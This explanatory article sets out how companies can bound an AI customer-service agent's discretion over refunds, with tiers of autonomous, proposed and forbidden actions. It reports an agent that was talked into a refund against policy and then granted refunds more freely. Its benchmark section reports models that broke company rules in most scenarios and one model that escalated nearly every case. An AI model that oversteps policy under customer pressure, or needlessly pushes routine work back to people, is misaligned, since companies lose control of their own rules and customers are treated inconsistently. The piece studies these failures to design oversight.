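# Setting limits on what an AI agent may decide alone

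## What limited discretion for an AI agent means

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that acts through software tools as well as producing text. It can look up an order, write to a customer or issue a refund. Companies now use such agents to settle complaints and refund requests, and vendors sell them ready-made. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services added such agents to its customer-service product on 30 November 2026. Many of the disputes that reach these agents have no single correct answer under the company's rules. Limited discretion means that the company lets the agent choose the answer in such cases, within boundaries stated beforehand, and requires it to pass everything else to a person.

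### A broken lamp

An invented online retailer illustrates the problem. It receives 10,000 disputes a month. A review by a person takes ten minutes and costs $6, and each wrongly refused claim loses the retailer $40 in business. If people reviewed every dispute, the work would take about 1,670 hours and cost $60,000 a month. Ten minutes is plausible. An adviser at L'Oréal once needed about that long, and some 15 screens, just to issue a discount code, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Refusing claims freely would not save the money, since 1,500 wrong refusals a month would also cost $60,000.

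One of the 10,000 disputes concerns a $45 lamp. The customer says it arrived broken but has no photograph, and is writing two days after the return window closed. The retailer's written policy is to accept returns within 30 days, ask for a photograph of any damage, and allow exceptions where fairness calls for them. At least five outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | Cost to the retailer | What speaks for it |
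|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing, or $40 in lost custom if the claim is true | The window has closed and there is no evidence |
| Replace | A second lamp and its delivery | An honest customer gets the lamp, and someone after cash gets none |
| Refund | $45 | The story is ordinary and the dispute ends |
| Refund with a $10 goodwill payment | $55 | The customer has had some trouble and may come back |
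| Escalate | $6, plus whatever the reviewer grants | A person can weigh the case and has more power to settle it |

A goodwill payment is money or credit beyond what the company owes.

The policy does not determine which of these to choose. Its return window suits people who change their minds about a purchase, and it has no separate rule for goods that break in transit. It includes a request for a photograph but no rule for when none is provided. The exceptions clause then makes every outcome possible again, without ranking them.

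Consumer law narrows the choice a little. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), uses refund requests as an example. A firm must design the agent around the customer's statutory rights, including those over faulty goods, as well as around its own terms. If the lamp did arrive broken, a British retailer may owe a remedy even if its return window has closed. The case therefore requires a factual judgement about whether to believe the customer, and a separate judgement about how generous to be, which arises only where the law and the contract leave the matter open.

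An agent's *authority* is what the company allows it to decide or do on the company's behalf, such as replacing or refunding household goods. Its *discretion* is the freedom to choose among several permitted outcomes when no rule settles the case. If the retailer had written "replace any item under $50 that a customer reports broken within 60 days", the agent would have authority to send a second lamp but no discretion about it. A *limit* is a stated boundary on the agent's authority. It can be set by money (no refund above $50), number of cases, type of decision, or how confident the agent must be. *Escalation* means passing the case to a *reviewer*, a person with more authority than the agent. A *trigger* is a condition that requires the agent to escalate, such as a customer's report of a cut from the broken glass. The *delegation policy* is the document that states the agent's purpose,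 authority, limits and triggers. The *owner* is the named person who sets the limits and is accountable for them.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, sets similar limits. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a person who must send a parcel overnight for no more than a set price. If the principal (the one who gives the instruction) has not named a carrier, the agent may choose one. Lawyers treat that freedom as implied authority, the power to do what the agent "reasonably understands" the task to need. The doctrine exists because instructions are often incomplete, which is also the retailer's problem.

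*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) puts the same idea in formal terms. Out of all the actions *A* open to an agent, the "delegation envelope" *D* contains those that meet four conditions together:

*D* = { *a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) }

The conditions are semantic (σ), evidentiary (ε), procedural (π) and institutional (ι). For the lamp refund, they roughly require that the refund answers the customer's request, the evidence supports it, the agent has taken the required steps, and the company permits an agent to issue it. The agent acts inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. In the lamp case, the agent can't tell whether the evidentiary condition is met, because nobody at the retailer has written down how much evidence a $45 claim needs.

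### Able, permitted, trusted

An agent's technical ability to take an action doesn't settle whether it should be allowed to. For example, a refund tool that works for $45 also works for $4,500. Patel, in *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails*, argues that it might be safe to let an agent recommend a refund but not release the funds. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, criticize development teams for leaving such decisions in prompts and tool definitions, where nobody reviews them as decisions. They want a written policy that sorts the agent's actions into tiers of authority before anyone builds the system.

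An agent may use its permissions badly without exceeding them. The retailer may permit refunds up to $50 and find that the agent grants every request or almost none, both of which are within the limit. The consultancy Thoughtworks says a customer service agent might comply with every explicit policy and still damage a relationship through poor judgement. It says a manager who delegates to a person considers ability, but also whether the person understands the objective, whether anyone can reverse the decision, and how much discretion the situation allows. Trust in this sense is a belief about how someone will choose among permissible options, and the company needs evidence for it beyond a working tool and a spending cap.

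OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, has a matching list of what goes wrong. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces damaging actions by language-model systems to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. At the retailer, an agent that only answers questions about delivery dates would have excessive functionality if it also had a refund tool. An agent that handles refunds would have excessive permissions if its tool could refund any order of any size, and excessive autonomy if it could pay out large sums without a person's approval. The remedies also differ, because removing a tool doesn't help if the agent needs it but misjudges when to use it.

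### How companies bound the discretion of staff

Companies faced these problems with employees long before they had agents. The most common device is the approval schedule, a table of how much money each rank may commit without asking anyone higher. The best-known case is the Ritz-Carlton hotel chain. In 1999 any Ritz-Carlton employee could spend up to $2,000 to correct a guest's problem or handle a complaint at once, according to *The Ritz-Carlton Hotel Company, L.L.C*, a profile that NIST, the US standards agency, published when the chain won a national quality award. An undated trade article in 4Hoteliers gives limits of $2,000 for busboys and housekeepers and $5,000 for managers.

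The details of the $2,000 allowance matter more than its size. The Ritz-Carlton Leadership Center's *The Power of Empowerment* (2019) describes it as an allowance per guest and per incident, which staff can exceed with the general manager's permission. The rule therefore has a limit, a unit for counting it and a route for escalation. The Center also reports that staff rarely spend the full amount and that the average is far lower, but it gives no figures and sells courses in the method. If the account is even roughly right, employees' own restraint keeps spending down more than the limit does. The company pays for that restraint through training, which NIST's profile puts at 250 to 310 hours in the first year.

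In *Facing the Customer* (1991), a working paper later published as *The empowerment of service workers* (1992), Bowen and Lawler ask whether such freedom suits every business. They compare "empowerment", which lets staff solve problems as they arise, with the "production-line approach", which scripts the work and leaves staff little to decide. Federal Express was their example of the first and UPS of the second, and both made money. When one of the two researchers asked 27 executives at a seminar whether empowering service staff mattered for their business, all 27 raised their hands, but Bowen and Lawler thought that too simple. Empowered staff cost more to select and train. Customers in the queue grow impatient while staff attend to the person at the front, and those who value fairness dislike seeing someone else get a special deal. Some employees give away too much, and others break a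 rule, such as an international airfare agreement, without knowing the good reason for it.

Bowen and Lawler advised matching the approach to the business. Scripts fit high volume, low cost and a stable environment, while discretion fits long relationships and frequent surprises. By that test, the retailer seems suited to scripts. But they also separated delivering a service from recovering after a failure, and a dispute is a matter of recovery. They observed that UPS appeared to run its deliveries by rule while giving staff more freedom to put things right. McDonald's used rules for both, and replaced a customer's cold burger unconditionally. The retailer could be just as generous to everyone who disputes a $45 lamp, which would remove the agent's discretion. The rule works for burgers because few people falsely claim that theirs was cold.

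Adding rules limits discretion only up to a point. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other officials who deal directly with the public, and argued that their individual decisions together become their agency's policy. Rules could not remove their discretion, because some situations were too complicated for a programmed response and some called for a reading of the person involved. Adding instructions could even make things worse, because when rules are so voluminous and contradictory that nobody can follow them all, staff pick which ones to enforce. Lipsky also wrote that society was not prepared to let machines make such decisions about people. He had schools, courts and hospitals in mind, where much more is at stake than in a refund for a lamp, but his account of how policy forms also applies to refunds. A retailer's real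 policy on late claims without photographs is the sum of what its agent does with them, whatever its website promises.

### What changes when the decider is software

Suppose 400 of the retailer's monthly disputes resemble the lamp case. Among a dozen clerks, some would lean towards paying and others towards refusing, so their mistakes would partly cancel out. A single agent leans much the same way in all 400. If it leans towards refusing, and half the customers are telling the truth, the retailer loses 200 times $40, or $8,000 a month, and there are no decisions by a more lenient clerk to reveal the pattern. The leaning matters most in cases like these because models apply explicit written rules almost perfectly, and *DelegationBench* (2026) found that the gaps appear where the delegation is ambiguous. But uniformity also answers the complaint about special deals, and it lets the retailer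 correct 400 decisions by correcting one agent.

A shared disposition can also change. *Preventing agentic AI drift* (Amla, 2026) describes a customer who talked a service agent into a refund against company policy and then posted a glowing review. The agent connected the refund with the praise and began granting refunds more freely. A change like this can affect every case handled under the shared disposition, whereas a clerk swayed by a flattering review would have been only one person with worse judgement. It could happen only if the agent carried lessons from one case to the next, through stored memory or further training. Amla names no company and gives no numbers, and his employer, Kyndryl, is a consultancy that advises firms on such controls. An IBM vice president, Suja Viswesan, gave Digital Today a similar account, possibly of the same incident. These accounts illustrate how an agent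 can go wrong, but not how often this happens.

The second difference is what makes the decider cautious. Ritz-Carlton wanted its staff to hesitate less, so it had to persuade them that they could spend money on a guest without risking discipline, as one of its vice presidents explained in JLC's *Owning the complaint*. An AI agent has no job to lose, and any caution it shows comes from its training and instructions. The retailer therefore cannot assume that a $50 limit will go mostly unspent, as the hotel's $2,000 limit reportedly does. The retailer also cannot pass the consequences down to the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* explains that a human agent who exceeds his authority becomes liable for what he did. The CMA holds a business responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even when another firm designed or supplied the agent, and a breach of consumer law can cost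 up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

Customers can also retry an agent within seconds by opening a new chat and telling the story differently, whereas retrying a clerk means queuing again and perhaps facing the same person. If the agent treats each chat as new and grants a doubtful claim one time in ten, a customer who tries up to ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of success. The retailer would see a 10% approval rate for such requests in its records, even though it was paying nearly two-thirds of the customers who were that persistent.

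## Choosing which decisions the agent may make

Settling one refund dispute takes several different kinds of judgement, so "handling refunds" is too broad to allow or forbid as a whole. An agent may make some of these judgements well and others badly, and some mistakes do far more harm than others. The company has to identify each judgement, test the agent on it, and decide how much of it the agent may do without a person.

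### The judgements inside one dispute

Settling the retailer's dispute over the $45 lamp takes seven judgements.

| Judgement | In the lamp case | How anyone could check it later |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | Did the lamp arrive broken? | Courier or warehouse records, if they show anything |
| Classifying the case | Is this damage in transit or a change of mind? | A second person reads the same messages |
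| Applying a clear rule | Is day 32 outside a 30-day window? | Arithmetic |
| Interpreting a vague rule | Does a claim fail without a photograph? | Ask whoever wrote the rule what it was for |
| Weighing one aim against another | Keep this customer, or discourage false claims? | Only over many cases, from repeat custom and claim rates |
| Making an exception | Should the closed window be ignored? | Compare other exceptions, if anyone recorded the reasons |
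| Setting a precedent | Will the next such claim get the same answer? | Wait for the later claims |

Classification determines which rules and statutory rights apply, even though it looks like clerical work. A mistake at this stage therefore makes later decisions wrong too. If the agent classifies the lamp return as a change of mind, it will apply the 30-day rule correctly but still refuse wrongly, and anyone who checks only the dates won't notice the error.

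Finding facts sometimes requires judging a person's honesty. The agent can look up the delivery date with one query, but to decide whether the lamp was already broken when the customer opened the box, it has to judge whether the customer is telling the truth. A company can let the agent search its records without letting it make that judgment.

A clerk can make an exception for one customer without setting a precedent, because the clerk can still be strict with the next. If an agent leans the same way in all 400 disputes like the one over the lamp each month, waiving the window once is close to waiving it 400 times, at up to $18,000 a month in refunds.

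### Five tests for each judgement

The company should ask whether it can undo a decision and whether anyone will prompt it to. Money sent to a stranger's card is hard to get back, whereas the retailer can reverse any refusal by paying the next day. But it will do so only if the customer complains again, and some customers will just shop elsewhere.

An estimate of the possible loss has to include every case the agent would decide the same way. A single $10 goodwill payment is trivial, but if the agent makes one on all 400 similar claims each month, the monthly cost is $4,000.

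The effect on the customer can be out of proportion to the sum. Refusing $45 for a lamp annoys most people, but refusing $900 for a refrigerator that never worked may leave a family without one for weeks. Blocking a customer's account on suspicion of fraud costs the retailer almost nothing that day, but it may label an innocent person a cheat.

Novelty matters because past cases give the agent examples to follow and give its owner something to compare its decisions with. Broken lamps are common, but a customer who reports an electric shock from the same lamp may be the first of many, and the lamp's price doesn't indicate how serious the problem is.

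Finally, the company should ask whether anyone can later tell if the agent decided well. If nobody can, the company will have learned nothing about the agent's judgement even after a year, and will have no grounds for widening the agent's authority. The lamp case is difficult to judge this way because the retailer will probably never learn whether the customer was honest.

A serious failure on any of the five tests should normally bring in a person. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because four good results could hide one disastrous one. The exception to bringing in a person is a small loss that falls on the company itself. The retailer can leave one $45 claim unverified, as long as it watches the total value of such claims.

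Some evidence also supports setting an agent's freedom task by task. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated beer distribution game, in which each firm in a supply chain orders stock from the next. Autonomy was only weakly linked to cost. More autonomy helped the firms upstream, near the brewery, but hurt those downstream, near the customer. Simulated beer orders are weak evidence about refunds, but the result counts against giving an agent the same freedom in every task.

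### Whether the task needs an agent at all

Ordinary software can make some decisions, such as accepting an unopened return on day 12, more cheaply and predictably than a language model. Arora and colleagues propose that teams decide whether a task needs an agent before they build anything, by completing an Agency Justification Record. This is a short document in which the team compares an agent with simpler alternatives and records its reasons. A task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of the record's six criteria. The researchers worked through two invented examples. One is a hospital system that prepares patients for discharge, with a coordinating agent and three specialist agents, one for medicines, one for insurance and scheduling, and one for discharge instructions. The other is an agent that checks programmers' code changes against style rules and comments on them.

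| Criterion | Hospital discharge | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reliably fix the steps or their order beforehand | Met: exceptions are common | Not met: the team can list most checks |
| The work depends on free text or ambiguous material | Met: clinical notes, insurers' letters | Not met: structured changes, explicit rules |
| The task requires action across other systems | Met: patient records and insurers' systems | Not met: it only reads one code repository |
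| Someone can see whether it is going well before harm occurs | Met: reconciled medicines, clinician's sign-off | Met: accuracy of the comments |
| The team can bound the harm | Met: nothing is final without a clinician | Met: a developer checks each comment |
| The team sets a measurable advantage over the present method | Met: at least 20% fewer delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes | Not met: little expected gain |

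The hospital agent passes, but the code reviewer fails four criteria. Arora and colleagues recommend replacing it with a single prompted model, which is still AI but doesn't plan or change anything in other systems. Nobody can verify the sixth criterion before the agent exists, so the team only has to commit to a threshold and a way of measuring it. This prevents the team from picking a flattering measure afterwards.

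Any of four conditions rules out an agent, however many criteria the task meets: a fixed workflow already performs adequately, nobody can verify the outcomes, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team wants several agents only because the design looks neat. Read literally, the high-stakes condition would rule out the hospital agent, since a medication error can kill. That agent is still acceptable because a clinician approves the result. The condition therefore makes sense only for what the agent does on its own, so a team needs some idea of where people will step in before it can finish the record.

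The retailer's record would split the 10,000 disputes. Returns within the window would go to ordinary software. Cases like the lamp meet the criteria on open-endedness, free text and action across systems, because the agent must read the customer's story, look up the courier's data and issue a payment. They do worse on whether anyone can see how the work is going. For the sixth criterion, the retailer might require the combined cost of reviews, wrong refusals and wrong payments to fall by 20% over three months. If its staff made no mistakes, that would mean a drop from $60,000 a month to $48,000.

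No one has yet shown that teams who complete the record choose better. Arora and colleagues developed it with advice from only two senior practitioners, one in enterprise agents and one in healthcare, and they name testing on real systems as the next step. For now, the record is useful because a team completing it has to write down claims that somebody else can dispute.

### Acting alone, proposing, and never doing

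Once an agent is warranted, Arora and colleagues sort its actions into three tiers in a companion document called the Agentic Delegation Policy. The agent may take autonomous actions without review. It may propose advisory actions, but a person must approve them before it carries them out. It may never take prohibited actions, whatever its instructions. The tiers follow OpenAI guidance, which ties an agent's risk to whether it can change data, whether anyone can reverse the action, what permissions it needs, and how much money is at stake.

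The hospital agent may read the patient's chart and compare medicine lists by itself. It flags discrepancies and drafts discharge instructions for a clinician. It may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient, or change a standing prescription. The words "whatever instructions it receives" matter more at the retailer, because most of the agent's instructions there come from customers who want something. A prohibited action stays prohibited even if a customer claims that a manager has approved it, though people at the company may still take that action themselves.

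In both worked examples, everything in the autonomous tier is reading, retrieving or analysing, so neither agent spends money alone. The scheme's definition of the tier gives read-only operations and computations that need few resources as examples. A retailer that lets its agent refund $45 without review is going beyond all of these cases.

The advisory tier also delegates more authority than it seems to. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish an agent's authority from its autonomy, which is how independently it decides in practice. They count interpreting and prioritising information as a form of delegated authority. If the agent tells a reviewer that "the customer can't support the claim", it has already judged the evidence, and the reviewer may only be confirming that judgment. The retailer should therefore decide separately whether the agent may characterise a customer's honesty, even in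 a proposal.

### Why a small payment can be a big decision

Approval schedules usually sort decisions by amount, as the Ritz-Carlton's $2,000 allowance did. Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, also lets each government department spend up to set amounts without asking. But according to its guidance *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026), now part of the handbook *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury can never delegate spending that is novel, contentious or repercussive. This holds "irrespective of size", and even if the payment looks like good value by itself.

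*Repercussive* spending may set a precedent or create expectations of further spending, including expectations with no legal force. Whether spending is *novel* depends on who is spending. Buying military equipment, for example, is routine for the Ministry of Defence but novel for the Department for Transport. *Contentious* spending goes against what Parliament and the public would expect. It includes payments with a high risk of fraud or a significant legal risk, and payments that may appear to reward failure.

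Two items on the Treasury's list of examples resemble decisions a complaints desk might make. One is settling a compensation claim in a way that may prompt further claims. The other is departing from published or internal policy, unless the policy clearly delegates the discretion to do so. The retailer's policy allows exceptions "where fairness calls for them" without stating who may make them. By the Treasury's standard, that wording would not be enough to let an agent make exceptions.

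Suppose the retailer has sold 3,000 lamps from a batch with a faulty switch, and the first customer to complain asks for $15 for the inconvenience. Another customer returns a $400 wardrobe, unopened and within the return window. A $50 limit would let the agent pay the $15 but make it escalate the wardrobe refund, which requires no discretion because a clear rule covers it. Paying the $15 may commit the retailer to paying all 3,000 buyers, a total of $45,000, once the others hear about it.

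HM Treasury says its central position may let it identify repercussions better than a single department can. An agent in a single chat is even less able to identify them than a department, unless one of its tools shows how many other people have complained about the same lamp.

The Treasury has kept this rule while raising its limits on the amount of spending. The Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* announced higher main limits for most departments for 2026–27. At that time, the approval threshold was £3 million for some guarantees and £0 for novel, contentious or repercussive spending. A company can likewise raise its agent's financial limit without letting the agent set precedents.

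Recognising a novel case is itself a judgement. The Treasury concedes that the assessment is often subjective, and gives it to a senior official who must defend it to auditors. An agent can't carry that responsibility, so the retailer needs signs that software can detect, such as a third complaint about one product in a week, or a request for a remedy that no rule lists. It also needs a default. Under HM Treasury's *Delegated authority guidance expenditure categories subject to specific controls*, a transaction that doesn't meet all the agreed criteria counts as novel, contentious or repercussive, and goes up for approval.

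People can set the precedents without handling every case. When a statute requires the Treasury's consent to spending, the Treasury may approve in advance any spending that meets detailed and objective criteria, and then check samples. The retailer's owner could likewise write a clear rule for what to pay buyers of the faulty lamp, and the agent could then make the 3,000 payments.

### Decisions that the law reserves for people

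Legislators have drawn similar lines, though in different places. German administrative law draws the line by the type of judgement a case requires. Section 35a of the federal administrative procedure act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, has since 2017 allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the case leaves neither *Ermessen* (discretion over what consequence to impose) nor *Beurteilungsspielraum* (latitude in judging whether a vague legal term fits the facts). In the retailer's case, choosing between a replacement and a refund is a matter of *Ermessen*, and deciding whether the customer's trouble was serious enough for "fairness" to call for an exception involves something like *Beurteilungsspielraum*.

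This text is still current after the act's amendment in July 2026. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), a law to cut red tape, changed the act's provisions on electronic communication and public consultation but not section 35a. That section may still change, because the German government's modernisation agenda includes a legal basis for fully automated decisions, according to the industry association Bitkom.

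The rule prevents automation even when a decision involves only a trivial choice. The federal aviation office wanted to automate its fee notices for drone registrations. According to a Bundestag document, a new legal basis would not be enough, because the fee regulation set a range and choosing a figure within it required discretion. Replacing the range with a fixed fee would remove the obstacle. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* applies the same test to notices about the broadcasting fee, which every household owes at a standard rate.

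Even clear rules can miss something about the individual. A legislative text from the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, requires an authority that automates decisions to consider significant facts that a person reports and that the automatic procedure would not have found. Under the same duty, the retailer would have to consider a customer's report of having been in hospital when the return window closed.

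Section 35a binds only public authorities. If it applied to the retailer, it would forbid limited discretion altogether. A state has reason to be stricter than a retailer, since citizens can't switch to a competing tax office.

Austria relies more on the chance to object. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the lower house voted in September to allow fully automated written decisions, such as fee notices and general subsidies. The authority must label them, and anyone who objects within two weeks gets a new decision from a person. The bill also lets authorities grant some benefits without an application, modeled on the existing family allowance. Opposition members objected that each authority, rather than parliament, would choose where to automate, and that the law didn't specify who is responsible for mistakes. Another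 complaint was that an authority could cancel a decision within two months if it suspected an automated error, leaving people unsure whether they could rely on the decision. Customers would face the same uncertainty if a retailer took back refunds it had already granted.

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, limits automated decisions according to their effect on the person. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Refusing someone $45 for a lamp will probably seldom be significant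 enough, although refusing money that is legally owed might count as a legal effect. Closing the account of a trader who depends on it for a living is a much clearer case of a significant effect.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even when a person makes the final call. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision when lenders draw strongly on it. An agent's proposals could be treated the same way if reviewers nearly always accept them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rewording of Article 22 that would make its exception for contracts easier to use.

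California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, limits health insurers' use of AI according to the outcome of the decision. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, must make those decisions and consider the individual patient's circumstances. The prohibition does not mention approvals, but the same provision assigns determinations of medical necessity in general to licensed professionals.

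### Granting and refusing

SB 1120 protects people whose treatment is at stake, and the stakes in a claim over a lamp are not comparable. The retailer's two possible mistakes also cost about the same, since paying a false claim costs $45 and refusing a true one costs $40 in lost business. Treating refusals more cautiously therefore needs another justification.

Which decisions an agent may make alone depends mainly on who is harmed by its mistakes. If a retailer's agent pays a false refund claim, the retailer loses its own money, a risk it accepted when it deployed the agent. A customer whose valid claim is refused loses money, and perhaps something the law entitles her to, though she had no part in the choice to deploy the agent. The retailer can also limit its losses from false claims by capping its total spending on refunds. It has no equivalent figure for wrong refusals, because customers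 who give up leave no record that they were right.

Rules that restrict refusals should also restrict delays, as California's do. An agent that can't refuse the lamp claim could still keep asking for photographs of a lamp the customer threw away last week until the customer gives up. Any restriction on refusals therefore also has to limit repeated requests for evidence.

Granting claims too freely also does harm. If the agent paid all 400 claims like the lamp one and half were false, the retailer would lose 200 times $45, or $9,000 a month, slightly more than the $8,000 it would lose by refusing them all. The share of false claims would probably rise above half once people learned that the agent always pays. HM Treasury counts a high risk of fraud as a reason to withhold delegation whatever the sum. Paying freely can also be unfair if payment depends on asking or on telling the story well,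 because confident and practised complainers get money while equally inconvenienced customers who accept a first answer get none. Honest customers eventually pay for the false claims through higher prices.

These objections rule out letting the agent grant claims without limit, but the rules for granting and refusing can still differ. A cap on total payments limits the cost, and claims that show signs of fraud can go to a person before any money is paid. Unequal treatment is harder to prevent, and a cap may make it worse by favoring customers who complain early in the month. The solution is to set a standard remedy for each common problem, so that a customer with a late parcel gets the same $5 however well she argues. This leaves the agent less discretion, which is probably worthwhile in routine cases.

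Sending every refusal to a person would also be expensive, at $18,000 a month if 3,000 of the 10,000 disputes end in refusal. Many refusals will rest on a clear rule and undisputed facts, such as when a customer admits she wore a dress for six months. Austria's method suits these. The agent refuses and discloses that software made the decision, and the customer has two weeks to ask for a fresh decision by a person. If 2,000 refusals are of this kind and one customer in ten asks, reviewers see 1,200 cases instead of 3,000, at a cost of $7,200. Some wronged customers will not ask, so the method should not extend to refusals that depend on the agent's judgment of whether someone is telling the truth.

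### The retailer's decisions sorted

The table below sorts the lamp case and similar cases into the three tiers. For a "propose" decision, the agent escalates the case with a recommendation. For a "never" decision, it escalates the case without promising the customer anything. The $50 limit is a placeholder.

| Decision | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up orders, delivery dates and earlier claims | Act alone | Reading changes nothing, and records settle the answer |
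| Classify a claim as damage, late delivery or change of mind | Act alone, unless the customer disputes it | A second reader can check it, but a mistake may cost the customer statutory rights |
| Accept an unopened return within 30 days | Act alone, or leave to ordinary software | A clear rule applies, whatever the price |
| Refuse a late return when the customer agrees on the dates and reports no fault | Act alone, with a fresh decision by a person on request | A clear rule and undisputed facts |
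| Replace or refund an item under $50 on the customer's word | Act alone, within a monthly total | Nobody can check the story, but the loss is small and falls on the retailer |
| Refuse the same claim because the story seems doubtful | Propose | The customer bears the mistake, and it may never come to light |
| Pay a goodwill amount that the policy fixes for a listed kind of trouble | Act alone | The owner has already weighed the aims |
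| Pay goodwill for a kind of trouble that the policy does not list | Propose | It may set a precedent, however small the sum |
| Make an exception that the policy does not clearly delegate | Propose | The agent would tend to repeat it in every similar case |
| Block a customer's account for suspected fraud | Propose | The effect on an innocent person could be serious |
| Settle a claim for injury or admit legal liability | Never | The stakes are high and the commitment is hard to undo |
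| Promise a remedy to every buyer of a faulty product | Never | This sets policy, which is the owner's job |
| Change its own limits or tiers | Never | The limits would no longer bind it |

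## How AI agents behave when the policy leaves room

The retailer's tiers let its agent pay for a $45 lamp on the customer's word, but stop it from refusing because the story seems doubtful. An agent could follow those tiers and still pay every customer or escalate every case, so the owner needs to know which it tends to do before choosing any figures. Several research teams have measured this tendency, mostly by having one language model play the agent and another play the customer. One AI company also let a model run a real shop.

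### The same case, decided twice

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 400 return requests built around Amazon's published return policy. The researchers first searched the policy for clauses that a reasonable person could read in more than one way. One allows returns of goods in "original or unused condition" without defining what qualifies. Another lists intact tags, seals and packaging as conditions, but leaves open whether a customer who fails one of them loses all or part of the refund. The researchers then had a language model write cases that depended on such clauses, kept 40, and paired each with ten invented customers, played by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent could look up the order and ask questions before choosing a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal or an escalation.

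Four models played the agent: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios, and each reached a different outcome in 13.3%. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out in 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for an agent a company would buy today.

A retailer normally runs one model, so that model's consistency matters more to it than agreement between models. Borkakoty and colleagues ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios and compared the outcomes in pairs. GPT-4.1's outcomes matched 69.5% of the time, Qwen3.6-35B's 46.7%, GPT-5's 34.2% and gpt-oss-120b's 28.6%. These figures aren't comparable with the 4.2%, because four decisions have more ways to differ than two. Pairs of outcomes from different companies' models matched 26.7% of the time, and pairs from GPT-4.1 and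 GPT-5 matched 21.1%, which is close to chance. Across all the conversations, 34% ended in a full refund, 18% in a refusal, 16% in an escalation and 13% in a partial refund. Two outcomes drawn at random in those proportions would match about 20% of the time.

An agent with a steady overall leaning may therefore still decide the same lamp case differently from one chat to the next. The models' decisions in single cases changed between runs, but their average quality scores hardly moved, with a standard deviation of at most 0.11 on a five-point scale. If refund rates are equally steady, the retailer can forecast its monthly bill but can't tell a customer what to expect. This inconsistency also rewards customers who retry a refused claim in a new chat.

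Some of the variation did not come from the agent's judgement. The simulated customer's wording changed between runs, and it revealed some facts only when the agent asked, so two runs could end with different evidence. Counting similar outcomes as different also inflates the disagreement. Borkakoty and colleagues repeated the test with 100 airline scenarios, running each three times. GPT-5 changed its outcome in 46 scenarios, but in only 23 after the researchers merged outcomes that meant nearly the same thing. GPT-4.1 changed its outcome in 16.

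Human annotators confirmed that the policy does not settle these cases. Three of them read ten of the return requests and marked every outcome that an agent might plausibly apply. They marked an average of 4.1 outcomes per case and disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten cases. But they did not have to choose a single outcome, so the exercise can't show whether human clerks would be as erratic as the models.

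### Which way agents lean

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) presents models with 1,200 scenarios, each stating a business goal, a company rule and a situation in which the two conflict. In one, a large customer will cancel unless the company builds a special feature, which the company's rule forbids. The model, acting as an employee, must follow the rule, make an exception or escalate to a superior. The scenarios are built from 50 situations in each of four fields: customer support, hiring, advertising and finance. Each situation appears once without added pressure and five times with an added pressure to break the rule. Seven crowdworkers with job experience also answered each scenario. Their answers agreed only slightly more than chance would produce (0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

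In the plain scenarios, people complied 71.8% of the time and deviated 10.9%, which leaves about 17% for escalation. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b behaved similarly, complying in 65% to 71% of cases. GPT-4.1-mini escalated 79.8% of cases. Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen-3 reportedly deviated in 68% to 76% of cases. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and OpenAI and Alibaba have since released successors.

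Kawarada and colleagues score how closely a model's choices *Q* resemble people's choices *P* as

S = 1 − ½ [ D(*P*‖*M*) + D(*Q*‖*M*) ]

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A score of 1 means that the model divides its choices among the three options in the same proportions as people do. The table gives the scores for customer support.

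| Pressure | What the scenario might add | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Goal | Breaking the rule serves the company's strategy | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Risk | The customer threatens a public campaign | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Emotion or ethics | A loyal customer is in serious trouble | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
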